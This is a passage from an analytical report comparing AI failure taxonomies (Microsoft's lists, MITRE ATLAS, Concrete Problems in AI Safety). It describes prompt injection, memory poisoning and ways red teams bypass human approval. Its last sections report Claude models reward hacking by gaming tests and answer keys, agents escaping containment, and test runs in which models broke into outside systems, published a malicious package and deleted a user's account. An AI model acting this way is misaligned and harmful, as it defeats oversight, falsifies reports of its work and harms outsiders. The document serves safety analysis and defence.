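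The definitions can also mislead. The summary attributes natural adversarial examples to "hard negative mining", in which researchers run a model on many inputs and collect those it gets wrong. This search finds the failures but doesn't cause them, so the definition leaves their cause unexplained.

### One X-ray model, three labels

The unintentional categories overlap. Suppose developers train a chest X-ray classifier on 1,000 images from a specialist hospital, where 900 of the patients have lung disease, and 1,000 from a general hospital, where 100 do. The specialist hospital's scanner leaves a small mark in the corner of every image. A model that ignored the lungs and reported disease whenever the mark was present would be right on 1,800 of the 2,000 images, or 90 per cent. It would do about as well on held-back images from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital, whose scanner leaves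 no mark, it would miss every case of disease.

This failure is distribution shift, because the developers tested the model in one setting and it fails in another. It also fits natural adversarial examples, because an unmarked X-ray of a diseased lung is an unaltered image that the model gets wrong. It is also incomplete testing, because nobody tried the model at a hospital that had not supplied training images. All three labels are correct. The first describes the change in conditions, the second describes the input that exposes the fault, and the third describes what the developers omitted.

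None of the three labels mentions the mark, which is what the developers most need to know about. They could have found it by looking at the 200 images that the model got wrong before it left the first two hospitals. In that set, every image of a healthy patient has the mark and every image of a diseased patient lacks it. "Natural adversarial examples" comes closest to helping them find it, since it at least draws attention to individual errors. "Incomplete testing" would lead to a better test, which would reveal the fault without fixing it.

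If a fraudster copied the mark onto a healthy person's X-ray to support an insurance claim, the same weakness would count as a perturbation attack, which belongs to the other half of the taxonomy. In both cases, the obvious repair would be to remove the mark from the images and retrain the model.

### Pai's objection

Soon after the list appeared, members of a system safety mailing list discussed it. In one message, *Failure Modes in ML*, Ganesh Pai (2019) observed that many entries were failures of a machine learning component, while others belonged to the process of developing one and could cause the first kind. He asked whether it was common to combine the two.

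Pai did not say which entries he meant, but incomplete testing is surely one. It is an omission by the developers, whereas a failure is something the model later gets wrong, and either can happen without the other. Poisoning and supply chain attacks have a similar problem, since both describe what someone did to a model before it went into use, and the result could be almost any wrong output.

The objection is correct, and it matters most to anyone who counts failures. A hospital that logged the X-ray case under all three labels would appear to have had three failures, but it would have no rule for choosing just one. The mixture does less harm when a designer uses the list as a checklist. One of the more useful questions the list prompts is "Have we tried this at a hospital we didn't train on?"

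A worksheet for failure mode and effects analysis already solves the problem by giving modes, causes and detection separate columns, where the taxonomy has only one. For the X-ray model, the failure mode would be "misses disease in unmarked images", the causes would include the uneven training data, and the missing test would go under detection.

### What changed inside Microsoft

Siva Kumar and colleagues tried out their list with 23 outside partners, a standards organisation and several governments. They report one result, that developers and lawyers tended to think of familiar software attacks, and they revised the text to stress how attacks on machine learning differ. They don't describe the tasks they set or say whether two partners given the same failure chose the same category. The trial therefore revealed a misunderstanding that the list had to correct, but it provides very little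 evidence about whether the list succeeded.

Siva Kumar and colleagues say that Microsoft changed its software development process throughout the organisation. It gave engineers a threat model (a guide to working out how someone might attack a system) to use before releasing machine learning systems. It also gave security incident responders a standard way to classify machine learning vulnerabilities.

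*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is written for use in design reviews. It applies both to products built around AI and to products that only depend on an AI service, and it covers how to list threats and how to reduce them. This partly fills a gap in the taxonomy, where Siva Kumar and colleagues deliberately don't prescribe technical fixes because the right defence depends on the situation. Keeping attack names and fixes in separate documents is sensible, since the names should last longer, but an engineer who reads only the taxonomy won't learn what to do about an attack.

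Both documents drew interest from outside Microsoft. In an update to *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), the Shostack + Friends Blog asked for such models to have names and version numbers so that people could discuss them precisely. In later guidance, Microsoft still recommends the threat model for generative AI applications that handle sensitive data.

The severity scale, which Microsoft calls a bug bar, helps incident responders decide how urgently to treat a reported vulnerability. The machine learning supplement by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) covers nine threats. It merges the two attacks by malicious providers and leaves out ordinary software bugs, presumably because the existing scale already covered them. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues explain that they also left out all six unintentional failures because the supplement deals only with malicious behaviour. Responders therefore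 have an entry for a fraudster who copies the scanner's mark, but not for a model that misses a hospital's worth of lung disease without being attacked.

The categories changed slightly between the taxonomy and the bug bar. Siva Kumar and colleagues define reprogramming as using a carefully built query to make a model do something other than its intended task, and say that this breaks no access rule. The bug bar's example of reprogramming is a face recognition service whose weak access controls let outsiders build it into harmful apps. An engineer and an incident responder at the same company could therefore use the same word for rather different problems.

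Four years later, the company regrouped its vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced three broad categories, according to what the attacker does:

- manipulates a model's response to a particular request;
- manipulates the model during training;
- infers something confidential, such as the training data, the model's design or another user's input.

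Stealing a model directly from a badly configured storage account still counts as information disclosure, an older category, because the thief gets the model itself without having to infer anything from its answers.

Under the new scheme, an attack's severity depends mainly on its effect. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into a model's input so that the model departs from its intended behaviour. In its severity table, Microsoft rates a prompt injection "critical" if it steals another user's data without that user doing anything, but only "important" if the user first has to click on something. An attack that affects only the attacker is usually out of scope. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it means you can tell little about an attack's urgency from its name.

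The 2019 list has no entry called prompt injection. Its entry on reprogramming comes close, since both attacks use input to make a model do a different job. But the example in that entry is someone who misuses an image service to solve puzzles meant to keep out automated accounts. The more dangerous kind of prompt injection makes a model act against its own user, which a reader of the 2019 entry probably wouldn't have thought of.

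The taxonomy changed what Microsoft's engineers and incident responders had to consider about attacks, at least on paper. Siva Kumar and colleagues don't report how many designs were altered or failures avoided, and the half of the list that concerns accidents didn't lead to a threat model or a severity scale.

### The 2025 taxonomy for agents

In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a second taxonomy, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues). It lists 27 failure modes of agents and sorts them in two ways. Microsoft says the team drew on its own tests, reviews by other groups at the company and interviews with outside developers.

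| | Safety: harm to users or society | Security: loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel**: unique to agents | 4 modes, such as a scheduling agent that favours some users over others | 6 modes, such as a malicious agent that poses as a legitimate one |
| **Existing**: known from other AI systems but more serious in agents | 7 modes, such as stating false information as fact | 10 modes, such as planting instructions in an agent's memory |

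The split between safety and security only roughly matches the older one between accidents and attacks. Bryan and colleagues list "excessive agency" under security, but their example has no attacker. A manager asks an agent how to help an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has full access to the personnel system, dismisses the employee. In the 2019 scheme this would be an unintentional failure, probably a side effect.

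"Novel" also has a narrow meaning here. One novel safety mode covers agents that put their objective ahead of people or other systems. In the example, an agent that has to keep adding entries to a database notices that storage is running out and deletes all the existing entries to make room. This is the same kind of failure as the robot and the vase. The mode is new compared with chatbots, which mostly produce text, but the 2019 list already had a category for systems that act on their surroundings and do damage while pursuing a goal.

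The new entries are much more useful to a designer than the old ones. For each novel mode, Bryan and colleagues describe the likely effects and the kinds of system where it is likely to occur. For example, they expect attackers to disrupt the order of work mainly in systems with several agents and a flexible sequence of steps. Someone with only a diagram of a system could use this modest prediction to rule the mode in or out. They also discuss remedies, which the 2019 list omitted, such as giving every agent its own identity so that its permissions can be narrow and its actions traceable.

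### What a year of testing found

Microsoft published version 2.0 in June 2026. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes the first version as largely forward-looking and the second as based on twelve months of attacks by Microsoft's red team on agents already in use. The attacks confirmed some predictions, disproved others and exposed failures that nobody had anticipated.

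The clearest success was the prediction about human approval. Many agents must ask a person before doing anything risky, and Bryan and colleagues had listed ways to bypass that step. In their scenario, an attacker triggers so many requests that the tired user approves a harmful one. Over the following year, bypassing human approval was the failure that the red team exploited most consistently. Some attacks wore the user down with requests, and others built up to a harmful result in small steps, none of which clearly called for review. In several tests, the attack needed no human action once someone had started the agent.

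In the 2025 paper, Bryan and colleagues also discussed prompt injection from outside sources, in which an agent reads a document or email and obeys instructions hidden in it. They called it potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, partly because it can lead to others. The red team found it the most reliable way into a system and often combined it with memory poisoning, which also succeeded frequently. One successful injection could plant an instruction that the agent carried into later sessions.

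These are successes, but all three modes come from the "existing" half of the list. Bryan and colleagues already knew that such failures happened and predicted that they would matter more in agents. Such predictions help designers decide what to worry about, but they are easier to make than predictions of failures nobody has seen. The list was most speculative about the ten novel modes, and Microsoft's summary of the findings doesn't report a test result for any of them by name.

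Microsoft also doesn't identify the predictions that testing falsified, so readers can't tell which entries were false alarms. An entry saying that something might happen to some agents is hard to falsify. A year without a successful attack of a given type might mean that the attack doesn't work, that the red team didn't try it, or that few of the systems it tested had the relevant parts. The red team had also written the list, so it knew which failures to look for.

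### Seven additions

Version 2.0 has seven new failure modes. The table compares them with Microsoft's earlier categories.

| New failure mode | What happens | Closest earlier category | How new is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal | Agent compromise (2025) | Refinement |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the standard connections between agents and tools | Tool compromise (2025) | Refinement |
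| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and another agent believes it | Agent impersonation and incorrect permissions (2025) | Mostly refinement |
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A component from outside contains harmful instructions in ordinary language | Supply chain attack (2019) and tool compromise (2025) | New route for a known attack |
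| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Something on the screen looks harmless to people but instructs the agent | Command injection through images (2023) | Missing in 2025, known earlier |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases the agent's later steps | Memory poisoning (2025) | Largely unforeseen |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it asks permission | Prompt extraction (2023) | Known but underrated |

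Microsoft's descriptions settle only some of these classifications. Microsoft presents goal hijacking and plugin abuse as corrections to categories that were too coarse or out of date, calls the supply chain mode novel, and says the visual attack had no meaningful precedent in the first version. The other classifications are debatable. For instance, session context contamination would count as a refinement if the current conversation is treated as part of an agent's memory, as Bryan and colleagues' definition of short-term memory allows.

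The 2025 list could have included the visual attack. Microsoft had already warned in its 2023 severity classification that instructions to a model need not be text and could come in a specially made image. The 2025 definition of prompt injection also covers any data source that an agent reads, which would include a screen. But this broad definition would not have led a designer who checked the emails and documents going into an agent to also check for text too small for a person to read.

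Microsoft already had a category for capability disclosure but misjudged how much it would matter once models could act. The 2023 classification listed prompt extraction, in which someone gets a model to reveal its developer's instructions, but the severity table marked it "not in scope". Leaking a chatbot's instructions does little more than embarrass the company, but an agent's instructions can also reveal which tools it has and when it asks for approval. The red team found that many of its most damaging attacks depended on learning such details, often just by asking.

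If the three confirmed modes count as hits and all seven additions as misses, the first version's hit rate is three out of ten. If only the two modes that Microsoft presents as new count as misses, the rate is three out of five. Neither figure is very reliable, but the gap between them shows how much a hit rate depends on how broad the categories are. Calculating the sensitivity index that researchers used for vending machines and cockpits would also require the number of false alarms, which Microsoft has not published.

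Much of what the 2025 list missed came from the plugins and tools that people connected to their agents. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, appeared in January 2026, and its users created more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours. Investigators soon found 336 malicious plugins in its marketplace. Meanwhile, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the usual way to connect models to outside tools, and 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software were published in 2025. A list organised around a system's parts needs a new entry whenever developers add a part. Organising it around mechanisms, such as an agent's inability to tell data from instructions, would mean fewer revisions but would give the designer of a particular product less to check.

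Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* acknowledges that the company cannot anticipate every misuse or unexpected behaviour. Microsoft advises people who build agents to take each category in version 2.0 and ask whether the failure could occur in their system, under what conditions, and what would detect or prevent it. This closely resembles the point in SHERPA where the analyst decides which errors are credible, but Microsoft's reader has to ask about a whole system rather than one small step at a time.

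All seven additions concern attackers, which is unsurprising because they came out of a year of staged attacks. A red team is more likely to discover what an adversary can make an agent do than what an agent will do when nobody interferes. In October 2026 Hayete Gallot, the head of Microsoft's security business, warned that agents may collude to reach their objectives "without needing to be compromised". Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions* connects her warning with an incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents escaped containment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

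The 2025 taxonomy covers part of this. Its "insufficient isolation" entry describes an agent that reaches systems outside its intended scope, and a designer who took that entry seriously would build stronger barriers. But the taxonomy has no failure mode for agents that cooperate towards something nobody asked for. Bryan and colleagues list "agent misalignment", in which an agent pursues a purpose its user or creator does not want, among the effects of other failures.

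## What does MITRE ATLAS tell someone who is designing a system?

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Unlike Microsoft's lists, it leaves out accidents. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, built it with Microsoft and other partners. It began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE relaunched it a year later as ATLAS, which stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems.

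### Aims and means

ATLAS takes its layout from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers and networks. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and some techniques are divided into sub-techniques. MITRE links techniques to mitigations, which are defences that may help. Case studies list, in order, the techniques used in actual attacks and staged exercises.

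CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security staff, describes one such exercise. In 2020 Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that approved requests for cloud computing resources. The table matches the steps of the attack to tactics and adds a question that a designer might ask about each step.

| What the red team did | Tactic | Question for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Sent queries through the model's normal interface | AI Model Access | How many queries does one user need? |
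| Built a copy from the answers and found inputs that the copy mishandled | AI Attack Staging | Would anyone notice this pattern of queries? |
| Used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused | Impact | Does anything besides the model check an approval? |

AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging are the only tactics unique to ATLAS. The other 14 come from ATT&CK, because an intruder with a stolen password moves through a network in much the same way whether the target is a model or a payroll database.

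Someone with only a diagram of a system can use the catalogue to predict some of the attacks it may face. CyberDefenders' guide points out that a public interface exposes a model to copying and evasion, and that retraining on material from users exposes it to poisoning. Connecting a language model to tools exposes it to prompt injection that leads to real actions. These predictions are coarse, but a designer can check them before the system is built. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a consultancy's short review, also recommends the catalogue for threat modelling, on the grounds that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks.

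Every ATLAS entry starts from an attacker's aim, so ATLAS has no place for failures that nobody intended. For example, a model might treat a mark left by a hospital's X-ray scanner as a sign of disease. If a fraudster copies the mark onto a healthy patient's X-ray, the technique is "Evade AI Model". If the model misses disease at a hospital whose scanner leaves no mark, ATLAS has no technique for the failure, although the repair is the same.

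ATLAS sorts attacks by the attacker's behaviour, which suits the security analysts who use it most. An analyst watching a system's logs can see a burst of strange queries, but not a flaw in the training data. Sorting by behaviour helps the analyst recognise an attack in progress. A designer needs to know which feature of the system makes the attack possible, and has to work that out from the attacker's behaviour.

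### How strong is the evidence for a technique?

In September 2025, with version 5.0 of the data, MITRE began to label each technique by its maturity. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in an academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

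A designer who is short of time can start with the "realized" techniques, which the website can now filter for. But the label records what has happened somewhere, which may have little to do with the designer's own product. A technique's level also never falls, so it stays "realized" even if every vendor has since fixed the weakness. A technique can't be labeled "realized" until people are using the kind of system it targets, so the "feasible" entries may well matter most to someone designing a new kind of agent.

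Even at the lowest level, a technique needs a successful experiment behind it, so ATLAS cannot list an attack that nobody has tried. It can at most help a designer foresee that a known attack will work on a new system.

### Upkeep or weak foresight?

ATLAS has grown very quickly since version 5.0.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
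| June 2021, launch | 16 | 30 | 17 | not stated | 13 |
| September 2025, version 5.0 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025, version 5.1 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026, version 2026.05 | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

The launch figures come from MITRE (2021), and the November figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's change log. For May 2026, the counts of tactics and techniques come from AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), which reproduces MITRE's own count. The counts of sub-techniques and case studies for that month come from CyberDefenders, and the count of mitigations comes from the training body EC-Council. MITRE has since released version 2026.07, according to its data file, *ATLAS* (2026).

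MITRE added 36 techniques to ATLAS in more than four years, then another 35 in eight months. By the following May, a team that had checked its design against version 5.0 had covered at most two-thirds of the techniques and sub-techniques in the catalogue.

Some of this growth is weak evidence about foresight. Nobody could have documented an attack on an agent's memory before agents had memories. More people were also looking for techniques. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project involving 16 outside organisations, including Microsoft, helped develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE also switched to monthly releases.

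MITRE's *Updates* (2026) list 697 techniques and sub-techniques in the company networks section of ATT&CK in April and 706 in October, a rise of about 1 per cent. This stability doesn't show that ATT&CK is better designed than ATLAS, since a list can be stable because its subject has settled down or because its editors are slow to add things. ATT&CK added prompt injection only in the October release, as 三村 (2026) reports in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*. ATLAS had listed it for at least a year by then.

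The number of tactics has barely changed since 2021. New attacks keep fitting the existing aims, so the top level of ATLAS covers attacks very well. But this level helps a designer least, because "the attacker wants to steal data" is true of almost any system that holds data.

### OpenClaw

A fairer test of ATLAS's foresight is whether techniques already in the catalogue turn up in a system that appeared later. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that spread quickly in January 2026, allows such a test. MITRE (2026) investigated four incidents dated between 25 January and 3 February, all the work of security researchers, and published the results by 9 February.

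MITRE matched the steps of each incident to ATLAS techniques and drew the resulting paths in a single graph, which shows where they overlap. The table is a simplified version based on MITRE's short descriptions of the incidents.

| Incident | Malicious instructions to the model? | Change to the agent's settings or standing instructions? | Use of the agent's tools or system commands? |
|---|---|---|---|
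| Control panels left open on the internet | Yes, typed in directly | Not described | Yes |
| Plugin with hidden instructions | Yes | Not described | Yes |
| Link that takes over the agent after one click | Not described | Yes | Yes |
| Web page with hidden instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The common techniques were prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such steps "chokepoint techniques".

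Suppose an attacker has six ways into an agent and could do five kinds of harm, and every attack has to pass through the agent's tools. That makes 30 possible attacks. Closing one way in removes five of them, while a reliable control on the tools would deal with all 30, including any that nobody has thought of yet. A step that many attacks share is therefore a good design target, and finding such steps is probably the most useful thing a designer can get from the mapping.

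The argument only works if attackers can't avoid the step. MITRE's graph shows which steps are frequent, but a frequent step may still be avoidable. For example, a perfect defence against prompt injection would apparently have done nothing about the one-click link. Four incidents are also very few, and they reflect what researchers chose to look for. Even if attackers can't avoid a step, users may need it too, since an agent needs tools to be more than a chatbot.

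MITRE's accompanying table covers 14 techniques. Five had entered ATLAS with version 5.0, about four months before the first of these incidents:

- poisoning an agent's memory or conversation;
- modifying its configuration;
- taking passwords from that configuration;
- collecting data from AI services;
- sending data out through the agent's tools.

Version 5.0 introduced seven full techniques, five of which soon proved relevant to a product that did not exist when MITRE listed them. This is good evidence that the catalogue can cover some of the risks to future products, though it would be stronger if someone other than MITRE had done the matching. The other two techniques are not clearly false alarms, since the table was not meant to be exhaustive.

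MITRE also reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but doesn't mark them in the table. The most likely candidates use an agent's tools against its owner, to harvest passwords or destroy data. Other entries, such as "Drive-by Compromise" and "Escape to Host", have names that ATT&CK has long used for attacks on ordinary computers. MITRE adds that people had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere, which seems to contradict "unique".

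Three of the 14 techniques had no mitigation yet, only the note "Still Under Investigation". One of the three was modifying the agent's configuration, which MITRE had named among the most common steps. One possible mitigation is to keep the safety settings where the agent cannot change them.

The most useful part of the table for a designer is a column, missing from the standard catalogue, that describes the weakness in OpenClaw that each technique exploits. According to one entry, the agent stores web pages, users' commands and plugin output in the same memory without recording which to trust. According to another, a single agent both reads untrusted material and carries out powerful actions. An engineer could find either weakness on a diagram of the system. Three different techniques have the same description in this column, that outside material injects instructions which the agent follows.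 Sorting by behaviour obscures the fact that all three present the designer with the same problem.

OpenClaw's developers used ATLAS themselves in a draft threat model, *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), which combines the catalogue with diagrams of how data flows through the system. Combining them is sensible, given how much the predictions of human error depended on a task analysis. The draft is dated 4 February, the day after the last of the four incidents.

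### A category that changed how people write software

Memory-safety errors are an example of a security category that can help designers. If a program written in C reserves room for ten characters and then accepts twelve, the last two overwrite whatever is stored after that space, which might be the value that records whether a user is an administrator. Another memory-safety error is using memory after the program has released it.

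C and C++ mostly rely on the programmer to avoid such errors. In Rust, a newer language, the compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects most code that could misuse memory. If a running program still tries to write past the end of a reserved space, Rust normally stops it.

Google had good reason to switch to safer languages for Android. According to Android's *Memory safety*, memory-safety errors had been the largest source of the system's vulnerabilities since its first release, and they made up more than 70 per cent of the total in 2019. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that by 2025 the share had fallen below 20 per cent for the first time. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, and much of the old code remains.

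Memory-safety errors can fall as a share of all vulnerabilities because other vulnerabilities become more common, so their density in the code is better evidence. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, with one potential memory-safety vulnerability found in them, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million, a difference Vander Stoep describes as more than a thousandfold.

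That estimate depends on a single flaw, and people have had less time to examine the Rust code. But even if reviewers found another hundred flaws in it, its flaw density would still be about fifty times lower.

The remedy isn't complete. About 4 per cent of the Rust code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers take over some of the checks, for example to control hardware directly. The one flaw was in such a block. Google fixed it before release, and a separate defence in Android's memory system would have stopped anyone from exploiting it.

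This classification succeeded because it names a mechanism that a compiler can check for before the code is ever run, so nobody had to predict which line would contain the next error. A catalogue of attackers' aims would have listed the same errors in several columns, since an intruder can use one error to get in, gain permissions or steal data.

### Is there a Rust for prompt injection?

Prompt injection is the obvious ATLAS technique to compare. PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS data, lists the technique's maturity as "realized". MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* defines it as malicious input that makes a language model "act in unintended ways". This definition describes an effect, so it includes both a user who persuades a chatbot to break its rules and a stranger who hides instructions in a web page. Hidden instructions are the harder design problem, because the user has done nothing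 wrong.

The mechanism behind prompt injection is fairly clear. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's web page as one long text. Training makes the model likely to follow the right instructions, but doesn't guarantee that it will. A compiler can tell whether a program might write outside its memory without knowing what the program is for. No comparable check exists for text, because "forward this to the accounts department" may be a proper request in one email and an attack in another.

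ATLAS's mitigations for the technique include guardrails, such as filters that look for suspicious input or output. A filter reduces the number of successful attacks, but an attacker can keep trying. If the filter stops 90 per cent of attempts and an attacker makes 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Testing helps a team find out how good its defences are. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) argues for automated tests of one ATLAS mitigation while developers are still building the system. Such tests only sample the possible attacks, whereas Rust's compiler checks every line outside the unsafe blocks against the same rules.

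MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, D3FEND, doesn't give designers a quick way to find defences either. It links attacks to defences through the files, messages and other objects that both involve, but the page for direct prompt injection, which MITRE calls *Direct*, doesn't define any of these objects yet.

Some researchers doubt that AI systems can be fixed permanently. In June 2026 the US standards agency NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it says supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. But a designer doesn't always need a model that is never fooled.

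Another ATLAS mitigation, restricting an agent's tools when it handles untrusted data, is much closer to Rust. For example, when an email assistant opens a message from a stranger, ordinary software outside the model could immediately switch off sending and deleting. Hidden instructions might still fool the model into giving its user a false summary, but it could not send the user's files to anyone. The protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so repeating the attack doesn't improve its chances.

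Android's programmers gained from choosing the safer language. Vander Stoep found that they had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and that Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Restricting the assistant, by contrast, stops it from answering a new customer by itself, which may be exactly what its owner wanted it for. The owner could approve each reply instead, but Microsoft's red team found human approval the easiest safeguard to bypass.

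## Did the categories of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" anticipate real failures?

ATLAS leaves out accidents. The best-known list of those, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is older than ATLAS and sets out five research problems about machine learning systems that cause unintended harm. Few such systems acted in the world on their own at the time, so the paper illustrates the problems with a fictional robot that cleans an office. Ten years later, agents have caused enough real accidents to compare with the list.

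### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where in the design something went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may have a good objective that is impractical to check often. In the remaining cases, the objective is fine but the learning goes wrong, for instance because the training data was too limited or badly chosen.

| Problem | What is wrong with the design | How the cleaning robot fails |
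|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Wrong objective: it ignores things that matter | Knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Wrong objective: it has an easy solution that the designer did not want | Disables its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Objective too costly to check | Treats a stray phone like a sweet wrapper, because it can't keep asking people what they have lost |
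| Safe exploration | Faulty learning: trying things out does damage | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting with ways to mop |
| Distribution shift | Faulty learning: conditions differ from those in training | Cleans a factory floor with methods that were safe only in an office |

These categories are closer to causes than to failure modes. A robot could break a vase because of a poor objective, a careless experiment or training in rooms without vases, and somebody looking at the pieces couldn't tell which. But a designer can examine the objective and the training plan before the robot is built, which Scott and Yampolskiy's tags don't allow.

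Naming the problem of side effects doesn't solve it. A designer who worries that a robot will break a vase can deduct points for breaking it, but an office contains many other breakable things. Penalising every change to the room would make the robot resist changes that people make. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing is better, but suddenly doing nothing is dangerous if the robot is carrying a heavy box. A designer could also penalise influence, measured by how precisely the robot's actions control its surroundings. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses would count for very little, because the robot can only press it or not press it. Amodei and colleagues discuss all of these approaches and present them as preliminary.

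"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made something like a forecast that its problems would matter more as developers used more reinforcement learning, built more complex agents and gave them more autonomy. It argued that side effects should be more likely in a complicated environment, and that a system may have to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

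*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by researchers at DeepMind, turns several of the problems into small test environments and sorts them into problems of specification and robustness. Two standard learning algorithms learned to earn the visible reward quite well but failed the specification problems. The researchers had predicted this because neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with such problems, but they had also built the environments to provoke the failures.

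In 2018 Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind added a third category, assurance. The description of *Safe Machine Learning*, an ICLR workshop, defines all three. Specification means defining the system's purpose, robustness means designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling it before and during use. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides the field in the same way.

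The workshop description puts reward hacking and side effects under specification. Safe exploration and distribution shift fit under robustness. Scalable oversight fits less neatly, since it concerns both how designers convey what they want and how they check the result.

The regrouping loses some detail. Calling a failure a "specification problem" helps a designer less than calling it "reward hacking". Assurance adds a place for failures that nobody noticed, which the 2016 list only touches on. But assurance is something developers do, not a way a system fails, so Pai's objection to mixing the two in Microsoft's list also applies here.

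### Reward hacking in language models

Of the five problems, reward hacking now has the clearest record of real failures. Coding agents are particularly prone to it, because developers often reward them for passing automated tests, and a program can pass a test without working correctly. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating. METR left out evaluations designed to draw out bad behaviour, so these cases were not deliberately provoked. The count does not show how often agents cheat.

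For an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic used a language model to search training episodes of its Claude models for cases in which Claude recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then broke the constraint. The search flagged between 1.7 and 4.1 per cent of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training.

The flagged episodes from one model, Claude Mythos 5, are mostly what Amodei and colleagues had in mind. In 42 per cent, the model wrote in its reasoning that the tests wouldn't check what it was about to do. In another 16 per cent, it guessed at the answer key. It once settled on 7 as the correct answer but submitted 6, on the grounds that the key probably had 6. A further 13 per cent involved loopholes. The rates did not rise over training, which Anthropic takes as a sign that training was not directly encouraging the habit. A language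 model judged what counted in all of these figures, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

Models that learn to cheat on tests may also do worse things. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It gave models a hacking exercise that they could complete only by breaking into a simulated Hugging Face. Eight of Anthropic's production models never broke in, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to reward hack did so in 38 per cent of runs.

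The result comes from a single specially trained model, and its uncertainty range is roughly 26 to 52 per cent, but the difference is still large. The result also goes beyond the 2016 category, which covers a system that games its own reward. That definition would not lead a designer to expect that a model rewarded for cheating on tests might later be more likely to break into another company's computers.

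### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

The assessment mainly concerns four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

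- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted a user's account.
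- **An internal research model** lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours, and broke into an unrelated system nearby.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for quitting did not work. It then broke into a third party's machine.

"Side effects" describes all four cases. Each model pursued the flag, and the task as written had no penalty for harming outsiders, just as a robot rewarded only for moving a box is not penalized for breaking a vase.

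Distribution shift seems to explain part of the Mythos 5 case, though Anthropic's follow-up experiments don't fit that explanation very well. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards concluding that they are in one. A model that treats the real internet as a training exercise resembles a robot that treats a factory as an office.

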